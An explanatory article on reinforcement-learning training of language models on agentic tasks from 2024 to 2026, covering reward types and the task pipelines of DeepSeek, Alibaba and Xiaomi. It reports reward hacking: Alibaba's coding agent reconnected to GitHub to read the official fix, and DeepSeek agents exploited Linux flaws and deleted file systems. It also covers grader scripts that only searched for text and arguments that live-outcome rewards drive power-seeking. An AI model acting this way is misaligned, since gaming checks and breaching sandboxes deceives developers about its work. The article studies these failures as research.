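# The move to long agentic training tasks and real-world rewards in AI, 2024 to 2026

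## How reward training works and what would count as a real-world reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it after pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text, and so acquires its knowledge and fluency by imitation. Reinforcement learning then adjusts how the model uses that knowledge. Developers don't have to write out the right behaviour beforehand, as long as something can score the result.

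In 2024 the leading developers began using reward training on a large scale for mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a program can check. Over the next two years they extended it to software projects, working copies of business applications and tasks that run for hours or days. A few developers now reward a model for real-world events, such as a user keeping the code it wrote. The length of a task and the source of its reward can vary independently. For example, a model can work all day in copies of business applications and still be scored against a stored answer key. How far developers have moved towards rewarding real consequences therefore depends on how they score the tasks, which terms like "real-world training" tend to obscure.

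### Attempt, grader, update

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group. In the basic training loop they describe, the model receives a task, which pairs an instruction with a grader. It attempts the task in an environment, which consists of the actions available to the model and the system that responds to them. The grader, usually a program or another language model, scores the attempt. The training software uses these scores, called rewards, to update the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

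A typical coding task starts from a snapshot of a software project with a bug that makes some of its tests fail. The environment supplies the operating system and the tools for reading and editing files. The model edits the code, runs it, gets the result and edits again. Tasks like this, with many actions and a visible result after each, are called agentic. At the end, the grader runs the tests. An episode is one such attempt, from the fixed starting state to the final score. The horizon is the number of steps or the amount of time between the start of a task and its reward. A mathematics problem needs little or no environment, since the model can reach an answer by reasoning without tools.

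The grader checks only what its designer set it up to check, so a model can earn a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require. This is called reward hacking. In the coding task, a careless setup may leave later versions of the project accessible, and a model can look up the official fix there. The update step treats a copied fix the same as an honest one because both are graded as a pass. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked robustness against reward hacking first among the qualities of a good environment.

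### Turning scores into a changed model

A score means little by itself. A pass on a problem that the model always solves calls for no change, whereas a pass on one that it nearly always fails is worth a good deal. The Chinese company DeepSeek devised a simple way to tell these apart, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out. The model attempts the same task several times, and the software compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

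advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries one mathematics problem eight times, earning a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, about −0.58. The two successes together carry as much weight as the six failures. A success would get about +2.65 if it were the only one of the eight, and +1 if it were one of four.

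For every token in an attempt, the software then computes the change to the weights that would have made that token more likely. It multiplies this change by the attempt's advantage and averages over the group, so that the model shifts towards the successful attempts and away from the failed ones. A cap on how much any one update can gain from shifting a token's probability and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model keep the changes small. In this basic form, every token in an attempt shares one advantage, so training reinforces a mistake in the middle of a successful attempt as much as the step that solved the problem. Longer successful attempts are likely to contain more of these mistakes.

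If all eight attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight fail, and the model learns nothing from either group. The standard deviation is zero in both cases too, so *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) writes the rule with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update equals the contrast between the average successful attempt and the average failed one, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. With k successes among G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G, which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.43 for two successes in eight, and zero when all attempts succeed or all fail.

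Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem solved 5% of the time and a group of eight, that is about 66%. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% across a collection of some 215,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open-source training system, proposes discarding every problem on which the attempts all agree and sampling more until the batch is full of mixed groups. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation on the grounds that it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard problems, but unanimous groups still give no training signal.

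This arithmetic matters more as tasks grow longer. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. At 2%, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 73% of the time. Making 64 attempts takes far more computation when the task is a day's work in a software project than when it is a school mathematics problem. The method also assumes that every attempt can start from the same point.

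### The starting point: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Before 2024, developers used reinforcement learning on language models mostly to produce answers that people preferred. A second model, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, supplied the reward. Barber and Denain date the current wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1 as a model that reasons at length before it answers, and reported that its performance kept rising with more reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding American mathematics contest for school students, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not describe the training tasks or the reward in that announcement, but according to Barber and Denain, the tasks were mathematics and coding problems with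 verifiable answers.

DeepSeek filled in much of the missing detail in January 2025, when it published a comparable model and its training method. Its researchers first trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model, without showing it any worked examples written by people. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. For accuracy, a mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, while a program had to pass a set of test cases. For format, the model had to put its reasoning between designated tags. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Even so, the model's average score on the AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew longer as it began checking and revising its own work. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of roughly 5.3 million graded attempts over 10,400 steps.

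R1, the model that DeepSeek released for general use, was trained with a wider mix of rewards than R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept the rule-based scores for reasoning problems and added a bonus for reasoning in a single language, because R1-Zero tended to switch between English and Chinese. For general requests, it used learned reward models that scored helpfulness and harmlessness. It used these models only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, it did not use learned reward models on reasoning problems.

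The need for a dependable grader also limited what DeepSeek could teach R1. The training set held 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, alongside 66,000 general requests. It left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check automatically. At this stage, the model wrote a single response, which a grader checked against a known answer, and it could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations took too long, a gap it began to close by training later models on agentic tasks.

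### Three kinds of reward

An online shop can illustrate the kinds of reward that developers have used since. In the first kind, an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, says how much money a customer will get back on an order, and the grader compares its figure with the correct one on file. This is a checked-answer reward, given for an output that matches a known answer or satisfies a written test. In the second, the agent processes the return itself in a copy of the shop's order system, and the grader then checks in that copy whether the right item went back to the right account. This is a sandbox-state reward, which depends on the state in which the agent leaves an isolated, resettable system. In the third, the agent rewrites a product page on the real site, and its reward is the next week's sales. This is a live-outcome reward, computed from something that happens outside the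 training system. It is closely related to the "grounded reward" described by the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton, who want agents to learn mainly from such signals.

The shop return comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests agents on customer service with a simulated customer. In one of its tasks, the agent succeeds only if it makes a single change to the database, returning a particular item from a particular order with the refund going to a particular credit card, and if its messages to the customer contain two correct amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can otherwise take any course. The grader thus combines a sandbox-state reward (the database change) with a checked answer (the two amounts).

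An agent can work in an elaborate environment without being rewarded for changing anything in it. In Barber and Denain's example, an agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a copy of the Airbnb site. It clicks, types and filters, and the grader then checks its final answer. Fixing a bug comes closer to being rewarded for a change, because the tests run on files the agent has edited. It still belongs with the checked answers, since the agent earns the reward by passing a written test. The learned preference scores in R1's last training steps fit none of the three kinds, because they predict what people would approve of and rely on neither an answer key nor an event in the world.

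### Five questions for any training setup

These labels settle the easy cases. For the rest it helps to ask the same five things each time.

1. Where do the actions take effect? They may change nothing beyond the model's own text, or they may change a copied database, a live website or a laboratory sample.

2. What does the grader read? This question decides the kind of reward, whatever the surroundings look like.

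3. Can the system be reset? The group-relative rule compares attempts that begin from the same state. A developer can restore a copied database 64 times, but a company cannot launch the same product 64 times into the same market. Li and colleagues call real-world environments "inherently irreproducible" and give this, together with cost, safety and privacy, as a reason for training in simulated ones.

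4. How long is the wait for the reward? R1-Zero went through its millions of attempts because a program could grade each of them as soon as it ended. A reward that takes a month to arrive slows learning, and it also goes stale. By the time it comes, training may have changed the model, so that the attempt is no longer on-policy data, the term for attempts by the same version of the model that is being trained.

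5. Does the reward depend on a change the agent caused? A model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature can receive a score from the real thermometer, and that is a live outcome, but the forecast does not alter the weather. Sales after a rewritten product page do depend on the agent, although they also depend on the season and on what competitors charge, and the grader has to separate these influences somehow.

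In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to answer questions by searching the live web, which they describe as reinforcement learning in "real-world environments". That description fits the tools. The agent sent its queries to a commercial search engine and opened the pages that came back. The researchers needed a cluster of 50 servers to handle thousands of simultaneous requests, and they had to work around rate limits and websites that block automated visitors. But the questions and their short reference answers came from existing quiz-style datasets, and the reward depended on matching those answers. An answer in the wrong format earned −1. Any other answer earned its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the reference that falls with both extra and missing words. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the agent writes "physicist Marie Curie", the extra word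 lowers the score from 1 to 0.8.

Training with real search seems to have helped the agent. It scored up to 7.2 points higher than agents that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on fixed, local collections of text. But its reward, like R1-Zero's, depended on matching a reference answer. If the facts had changed since someone wrote that answer, the agent would have lost points for finding the correct, newer fact.

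The table lists that agent alongside two of the earlier cases and one hypothetical. The hypothetical, from the research organisation Ought's essay *The spectrum* (2022), is a business adviser trained on the returns from its decisions about trades, product launches and hiring.

| | R1-Zero on a mathematics problem | Return in a copied shop | Question answered by live web search | Business adviser trained on returns |
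|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the actions take effect? | Only in the model's own text | In the copied database | In requests to real websites, which the agent only reads | In a real company and its markets |
| What does the grader read? | The final answer and its format | The database and the messages to the customer | The final answer and its format | Business results |
| Can the system be reset? | Yes | Yes | Roughly: the web changes, though stored results serve repeated searches for a period such as a week | No |
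| How long is the wait? | Until the answer is complete | Until the conversation ends | Until the answer is complete | Probably months or years |
| Does the reward depend on a change the agent caused? | No | Yes, inside the copy | No | Yes, mixed with other causes |

### Why the difference matters

An old argument in AI safety holds that systems rewarded for consequences in the world have more reason to seek resources and influence than systems rewarded for correct answers. Money, access and power over people help with almost any goal, so an agent that maximises its reward has reason to acquire them, and at the extreme to take control of the reward itself. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, credit the general thesis to Steve Omohundro's 2008 work and design an exception to it. Their agent cares only about reward in the current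 episode and works in a sealed room with a human operator. The episode ends when the operator opens the door, and all its rewards have been given by then, so nothing the agent causes outside can raise its score. A live-outcome reward removes that protection. If the score depends on sales, for example, the agent can raise it by influencing the buyers or whoever records the sales. The research organisation Ought expected capable systems to end up compromising sensors or corrupting institutions wherever that was the easier way to get a good evaluation. Steven Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), argues that AI systems are ruthless by default when they choose actions for their consequences, but not when they imitate people, which Byrnes considers the source of nearly all of today's language models' abilities. None of this shows that a closed environment is safe. The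 agent of Cohen and colleagues is a mathematical ideal that nobody could run, and an ordinary software sandbox is much less secure than a sealed room. Experiments on models that learned to cheat in closed coding environments have since tested part of the argument.

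## What developers disclose about their training tasks

In December 2025, DeepSeek reported training its newest model on about 85,000 agentic tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides the tasks into four groups and explains how DeepSeek made each group, which is enough to answer most of the five questions. The company's September 2026 account of a later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, adds a new source of tasks: failures that DeepSeek employees encountered while using the model at work. Xiaomi and Alibaba have described similar methods, which Alibaba used on a much larger scale. Anthropic discloses far less about its Claude models.

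### DeepSeek's 85,000 tasks

Most of the tasks involved searching the web or repairing software.

| Type of task | Number | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Code | 24,667 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| General | 4,417 | Synthetic | Written by models |

"Real" describes the tools here. The search agent searched the actual web, and the code agent worked on actual software projects. The code interpreter was a Jupyter notebook, a common program that runs pieces of code and shows the output of each. The model used it for problems in mathematics, logic and data science. For the general tasks, a model also built the environments, 1,827 in all. None of the instructions came from people using DeepSeek's products.

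A real environment in this sense needn't involve real consequences. The code agent changes a copy of a project, and the search agent only reads. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a main score on agentic tasks that came from a rule-based check of the outcome, with a penalty for length and a bonus for keeping to one language. These are checked-answer rewards. DeepSeek also added some search requests that have no single right answer. For those, a language model graded each response against a rubric, a list of criteria.

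DeepSeek used several models to write and check its search questions. One model picked obscure people, places and things from a large collection of web text, researched each with search tools, and wrote a question and answer from what it found. Several differently configured models then tried the question, and another model, also equipped with search, checked all the answers. DeepSeek kept a question only if the reference answer held up and every attempt was demonstrably wrong. This selects hard questions and should also remove many ambiguous ones, because a question with two defensible answers is rejected if any attempt finds the second.

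DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of six fields: mathematics, programming, logic, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. It then trained a single model to imitate examples generated by the specialists, followed by more reinforcement learning on a mixture of all the tasks. Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, used more than 10% as much computation as pretraining. That figure includes training on mathematics and ordinary conversation, so it overstates the computation used for agentic tasks. DeepSeek found that performance kept improving as it extended the reinforcement learning.

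The update rule also changed slightly. DeepSeek still compared attempts within a group, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* defines the advantage as the reward minus the group mean and no longer divides it by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success now gets +0.75, while a lone success gets +0.875. Under the earlier formula, the lone success would have received about 50% more than each of the two. DeepSeek also ignored failed attempts by versions of the model that differed too much from the current one, because learning from them could destabilise training.

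### From a bug report to a graded task

The code tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss software projects. A user who finds a bug can report it in an issue, and a programmer can respond with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often contains both a fix and new tests for it. The issue can serve as the task's instruction, the fix as a known solution, and any tests as the starting point for a grader. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes how issues and pull requests are converted into training tasks.

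1. DeepSeek collected millions of issues with their matching pull requests. Simple rules and a language model then filtered out pairs that lacked a reasonable description of the problem, a related fix or tests.
2. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 itself set up each project. It installed the other software that the project needs, got the tests to run and had them report results in one standard format.
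3. The known fix went into the project, and the tests showed what had changed. DeepSeek kept the environment only if at least one failing test now passed and no passing test now failed.

Suppose a project has 300 passing tests and the pull request adds two that fail on the unrepaired code. DeepSeek keeps the task if the known fix makes those two pass and the other 300 still pass. If the two still fail, the installation or the tests are faulty. If one of the 300 fails, either the fix has damaged another part of the project or the environment is unreliable. DeepSeek discards the task in both cases. Tens of thousands of environments passed this check, in languages including Python, Java, C++ and Go. During training, the model starts from the unrepaired project and has to find its own fix.

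The rule establishes that the tests can tell one broken version from one repaired version, but not that they cover everything the issue asks for or would accept a correct fix written another way. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in a much larger collection of tasks, built by a similar method at Alibaba and Zhejiang University. Some tests didn't match the task descriptions, so a wrong fix could pass or a correct one fail, and some descriptions were ambiguous or incomplete. The team built an agent to detect such defects, and it agreed with human labels about 79% of the time.

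They also argued that DeepSeek's before-and-after rule is too weak by itself. In their system, an agent writes the script that runs the tests, and the script has to fail on the broken version of the project and succeed on the repaired one. The agent can switch between the two versions to check its work. But it can meet the requirement without running the project, by having the script search the source files for a line that appears only in the repaired version. One script did this for a bug in a program written in Scala. Used as a grader, such a script would reward a model for inserting the expected text, whether or not the program worked, and could reject a good fix that was written differently.

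Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model inspect every script while the building agent was still working, and reject those that never ran the code. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the builder on 320 pull requests, 85% of the scripts distinguished the two states, but only 78% also passed the inspection. About one in twelve of the scripts that seemed to work therefore never ran the code. The team's own builder, a smaller model trained for this job, had a lower share of rejected scripts and slightly more successes overall.

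They started from 33.3 million pull requests made between 2021 and 2025, filtered them down to about a million, and ended with 807,693 tasks from some 53,000 projects. That is 33 times as many code tasks as DeepSeek had listed. The selection favours software that is easy to install automatically. On the 320 test cases, the builder succeeded with 85% of the Python projects and 58% of those in C or C++. C and C++ tasks make up under 5% of the final collection.

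A developer with a large collection of environments may use only part of it for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues first ran a strong existing model through the tasks, kept 500,000 successful attempts and trained a second model to imitate them. They then removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model and used reinforcement learning on the rest. In one run, where the reward depended only on whether the test script passed, a model with 30 billion parameters improved from about 32% to 42% on a benchmark of software repairs in several programming languages.

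Developers can also create tasks by deliberately introducing bugs into working projects. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 such tasks, with bugs introduced by models and simple rules. The developers kept a bug only if the project's existing tests caught it and undoing the change fixed it. They then had a description of the problem written and removed the test files that exposed the bug, so that the model being trained couldn't work backwards from them. One installed project can yield many tasks this way. According to Chen and colleagues, however, artificial bugs lack some of the complexity and rare difficulties of bugs that people report. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on tasks of both types.

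Xiaomi's figures fall between DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 120,000 code tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general ones. The instructions for 90,000 of the code tasks come from GitHub issues. The report labels them "real", whereas DeepSeek called instructions from that source "extracted". Xiaomi turned questions from programming help sites into another 30,000 or so tasks with their own tests. Because tests miss much of what matters in web design, a model scored the appearance and behaviour of each finished page from a video of it in use.

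### What the coding agents did with their tools

Alibaba's developers deleted the project's links to GitHub and its other branches to keep the agent from looking up the official fix. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, as training went on, the agent got around this by reconnecting the local copy to GitHub or downloading the project again, and read the fix there. Cutting off internet access would have prevented this, but the agent needed it to install packages and read documentation.

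Alibaba instead blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a word such as "git" or "curl", which are programs for fetching files, and told the agent why. The developers then read through attempts by hand and found no more of this cheating. With the block in place, the agent's average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130 during training. However, a filter on particular words stops only the methods its developers have already seen.

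The reward depended on whether the agent finished the task correctly. Alibaba lowered it for attempts that ran past the maximum number of turns, and separately penalised the tokens of tool calls in the wrong format. A badly formed tool call can therefore lose credit even when the attempt succeeds, which isn't possible under the basic group-relative rule.

### A travel planner made for training

GitHub supplies problems that come with solutions, but most office work leaves no such record. For the general tasks, DeepSeek had an agent create the environment, the problem and the grader. The agent receives a category, such as planning a trip, and collects relevant data from the internet in a database. It writes tools for searching the database, then a simple task with two short programs, one that solves the task and one that checks the solution. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises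 one program or the other until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder step by step, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary.

The solving program may use only the tools and ordinary computation, and can't read the database directly. This guarantees the task is solvable with what the model will have during training.

The example task in *DeepSeek-V3.2* is to plan a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou, with no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction repeated. Every place has to be in the city where the traveller is staying that day. The second day's requirements depend on the price of the hotel room. If the room costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the afternoon's attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. If the room costs between 500 and 800 yuan, only one restaurant has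 to be rated at least 4.0, and the limit for the attraction rises to 180 yuan. If the room is cheaper than that, the only requirement is that one restaurant be rated 3.2 or better.

DeepSeek wanted tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify, such as planning this trip. If the second city has 20 hotels, 50 restaurants and 30 attractions, there are 20 × 50 × 49 × 30, or about 1.5 million, ways to fill that day. The model can list the city's hotels, but it has to look up their details to know which rule applies. The checking program only has to look up one hotel, two restaurants and one attraction for that day and compare a few numbers.

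The written conditions make a plan easy to verify, but nothing outside them affects the score. A plan passes even if the restaurants are an hour apart, unless the agent that wrote the task included a condition against it. The model submits its plan as text through one of the tools, and nobody books a room or takes the trip. This is therefore a checked-answer reward, like the one for finding the cheapest listing on the copied Airbnb site.

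DeepSeek then discarded every task that its model failed in all 100 attempts, which left 4,417. This filter is lenient, because a task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing, although a group of eight attempts at it would contain a success only about 8% of the time. On a sample of 50 finished tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% at the first attempt, and GPT-5, the best of three closed models, solved 62%. The tasks were therefore difficult even for models that had played no part in making them.

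DeepSeek tested whether training on synthetic tasks improves a model's performance elsewhere. Its researchers took a version of the model that had learned by imitation and gave it reinforcement learning on the general synthetic tasks alone. It improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments were not in the training set. A model given reinforcement learning only on code and search did not improve on them. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, however, describes gains on other agentic tasks, mathematics and general reasoning after reinforcement learning on code. Xiaomi used a different model and roughly 120,000 code environments, so both results can be right. It is still unclear how much variety a developer needs to build into its tasks, which matters a good deal for the cost of training.

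### Rebuilding a failure that happened at work

By September 2026, DeepSeek had begun drawing training tasks from everyday use of its models. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it asked employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their daily work and, if they wished, to send back records and feedback. Employees also reported cases in which the model had failed. A pipeline turned this material into training environments. It imitated the tools that appeared in the records, including commercial office applications and specialised business systems, copying their input and output formats and the rules they enforce. It then recreated the circumstances of a failure, including how the user had interacted with the model, so that the model could face the same difficulty repeatedly.

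Suppose an employee asks the model to move a meeting, and the model sends the new time to the wrong client. DeepSeek can build a simulated calendar and mail system with the same two clients, repeat the request, and reward the attempts that notify the right one. The model can try this as many times as needed because no real client receives the message.

A real failure prompted DeepSeek to build the task but played no other part in training. The score doesn't include the employee's annoyance or anything the client did next. The model acts in a copy of the mail system, which can be reset to the same state, and a verification system written beforehand judges its actions. If the real mail system behaved in a way the copy doesn't reproduce, the model would learn the copy's behaviour. DeepSeek could correct that only by noticing the mismatch and rebuilding the task.

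Real use influences the model after a long delay, because users' complaints about one version determine what the next version practises. A live-outcome reward would skip the rebuilding and compute the score from what the employee or client did. DeepSeek's pipeline keeps the advantages of a resettable environment, but a person or model must still decide in advance what a good result looks like. The description doesn't specify whether the verification system checks the agent's answer or the state of the imitation tools. If it checks the state, as it would in the meeting example, the reward is a sandbox-state reward.

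The coding tasks drew on similar records. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* names two sources: employees' and partners' programming sessions with the model, and popular GitHub projects. From the sessions, DeepSeek kept the most complex tasks and those on which the model had done badly. An agent picks a starting point in a session or a project's history, devises several substantial tasks that could follow from it, and sets out what the tests should check. In the earlier method, a programmer had already solved the problem, and the tests had to agree with that solution.

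Because these tasks have no human solution, they need more checking. A second agent prepares the project in an isolated container, tests it and removes anything that might give the solution away. Several other agents then attempt the task. An inspector examines the environment and the attempts for faults in the setup, factual errors, tests that don't match the instructions and ways to earn the reward by cheating. If it finds any, a repair agent corrects the task, which goes through the checks again. Each time a task appears in a new training run, DeepSeek uses the new attempts to inspect it again. The company also trains a model to write tasks, rewarding it for those that are difficult and free of serious flaws.

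These measures didn't prevent cheating. During training, DeepSeek's agents often tried to earn rewards illegitimately or crashed their environments by accident. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that some agents exploited recently published security flaws in Linux, and some got answers from the servers that supply software packages. Others deleted essential programs or the entire file system. DeepSeek responded by tightening limits on what each sandbox could access and reach over the network, and by counting a crash as a failed attempt. With millions of sandboxes running at once, even a rare trick has many chances to succeed and be rewarded. Someone reviewing a task in advance would have been very unlikely to foresee a flaw in the operating system it ran on.

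The score also took account of how much the model wrote. For V4.1-Flash, each request carries an effort level *b* between 1 and 100, and the reward includes a deduction for the length of the reasoning:

deduction = min(*C*, *k*(*b*) × reasoning tokens / reference length), where *k*(*b*) = *k*₀ exp(−(*b* − *b*min) / *τ*)

*C* is the largest deduction allowed, *k*₀ sets the deduction per token at the lowest effort level, *b*min, and *τ* controls how quickly the deduction per token falls as effort rises. Raising the effort level by *τ* cuts it to about 37% of its previous value. The software compares only attempts made at the same effort level. The deduction also applies to agentic tasks, so even a pass-or-fail test can produce rewards that vary with how many tokens the agent uses.

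DeepSeek credits essentially all of its gains in this stage of training to better and more varied tasks, because it didn't change the training algorithm. The training curves support part of this claim, since scores on software benchmarks kept rising as reinforcement learning continued. V4.1-Flash also scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software work, compared with 54.4% for its predecessor. This is weaker evidence because the new model also had a different architecture and nearly twice as many parameters in its main network. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes how DeepSeek made the tasks but doesn't give a count by type, so readers can't tell how many came from employees' failures and how many from GitHub.

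### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, a long document on its abilities and safety test results. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The private datasets could include environments bought from suppliers, and the synthetic data could include tasks like DeepSeek's travel planner, but the description would also fit a model trained on neither. It doesn't include the number of tasks, an example of a reward, or an answer to any of the five questions.

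*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of these models as undisclosed, along with their architecture and size. Later cards seem to add little. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi found that the training section for those models, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did not differ meaningfully from earlier ones. OpenAI also disclosed little about the training tasks behind o1 in 2024.

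Outsiders cannot assume that Anthropic trains as DeepSeek does, but DeepSeek's results hint at what the published methods can achieve. On DeepSWE, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports 74.2% for its model and 74.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so training in reconstructed environments was enough to match a strong closed model on that benchmark. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes scientific work that requires expert knowledge, Opus 5 led by 51.8% to 31.2%. DeepSeek acknowledges that its model still trails "giant models" on such tasks. A difference in size may account for some of the gap, and different training tasks at Anthropic could also contribute, but outsiders cannot check this from the system cards.

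## Training on tasks that last hours or days

By the end of its training, Alibaba's coding agent averaged 130 turns per attempt, and its reward depended mainly on one check at the end of each attempt. Longer tasks make this kind of training harder because successful attempts become rare, a single score has to cover more actions, and hardware sits idle until the slowest attempts finish. Researchers have found partial remedies for all three problems, but so far, in the training runs they have described in detail, attempts last minutes, or an hour at most.

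### How quickly success becomes rare

If a task has 200 steps and a single mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 1.8% chance (0.98^200) of completing it. In 64 attempts, the model succeeds about once on average, and there is a 32% chance that all 64 fail.

| Reliability per step | 50 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
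| 99% | 61% | 13% | 1.8% |
| 99.5% | 78% | 37% | 13% |

Halving the error rate lets the model handle a task about twice as long with the same chance of success.

The pass rate on the 200-step task is just below the minimum of 2 or 3% that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted. One success in 64 attempts is a pass rate of 1.6%, and one in 128 is 0.8%, so a developer who can pay for more attempts can train on harder tasks. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. If training raises reliability from 98% to 99.9% per step, the model passes the 200-step task 82% of the time and has much less to learn from it. The developer then needs longer or harder tasks.

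Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, because they can recover from many errors. A coding agent, for example, can see a failed test and fix its mistake. But an early error that goes undetected can spoil all the work that follows.

### Sharing one reward among many actions

The group-relative rule's single baseline, the group's average reward, works well at the start, when all the attempts are in the same position, but less well later. Suppose an agent answers 10% of research questions correctly overall, 60% once it has found the right document, and 2% after a bad search. The rule still uses 10% as the baseline in all three situations. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, prove that a poor baseline adds noise to the update:

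added variance = average squared gradient × (baseline used − best baseline)²

If the best baseline is roughly the agent's current chance of success, the group average is off by 0.5 after the agent finds the right document and by 0.08 after the bad search. In an experiment with multi-turn search, Jiang and colleagues found that this error could become much larger as they allowed more turns. Group-relative training also became unstable on longer interactions, and the reward sometimes collapsed suddenly.

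A common remedy is a critic, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from the attempt so far. The Chinese company Tencent used one to train T1, a model with 122 billion parameters that works in a Linux terminal (Yang, Shi and colleagues, *T1*, 2026). Each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. If the critic predicts 0.2 before the agent finds the cause of a bug and 0.6 afterwards, and the attempt earns 0.7, the actions that led to the discovery get +0.5 and the later ones get +0.1. A useless command issued just before the discovery also gets +0.5, so it takes many attempts for training to separate useful actions from useless ones.

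With a critic, one attempt per task is enough. T1 trained on 512 different tasks per update, while eight attempts per task would have allowed only 64. But this critic was a second full-size copy of the model, and it had to be trained before its predictions were useful. In an early run, an untrained critic added noise to the updates for about half of the recorded steps, so Yang and colleagues trained later critics beforehand on a separate set of tasks.

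They also tried the group-relative rule on T1's tasks. The reward fluctuated without rising, and the model solved 51.7% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 at both checkpoints they tested. The run with a critic had reached 56.2% by its first checkpoint. The trial was short, and a group method can do better if failed attempts can receive different rewards.

### TEV-Gym: tasks with built-in milestones

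Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) at Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, built such a reward in *TEV*. Their TEV-Gym contains 1,170 environments in seven domains: software engineering, data engineering, AI and computer science research, mathematics and operations research, security, infrastructure administration, and quantum computing. One task is to turn six months of messy retail data into a clean database with two accurate summary files.

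For each environment, a program starts from the correct answer and works backwards.

1. It generates a complete, correct version of the data, such as the retailer's customers, products and transactions, and decides which parts to damage.
2. It divides the work into stages and records which stages depend on which. The median task has six.
3. It writes the data out as files and corrupts them as planned, for example by duplicating or deleting records.
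4. It gives the agent the damaged files and written instructions, and keeps the correct version hidden.

The program therefore has the correct result for every stage. Coding agents wrote these programs and the researchers reviewed the specifications, but no language model helps produce individual environments or grade attempts. The program can also make a task longer by generating more data. An environment is accepted only if each of 14 known ways of cheating, such as submitting an empty file or copying the input, scores zero.

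After every turn, the grader compares the agent's files with the hidden data and computes a progress score between 0 and 1. Each milestone has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A milestone can't earn more credit than the weakest milestone it depends on, so correct sales totals based on a half-correct table count as half correct. The reward for the whole attempt is:

reward = (1 for submitting a correct solution, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × final progress

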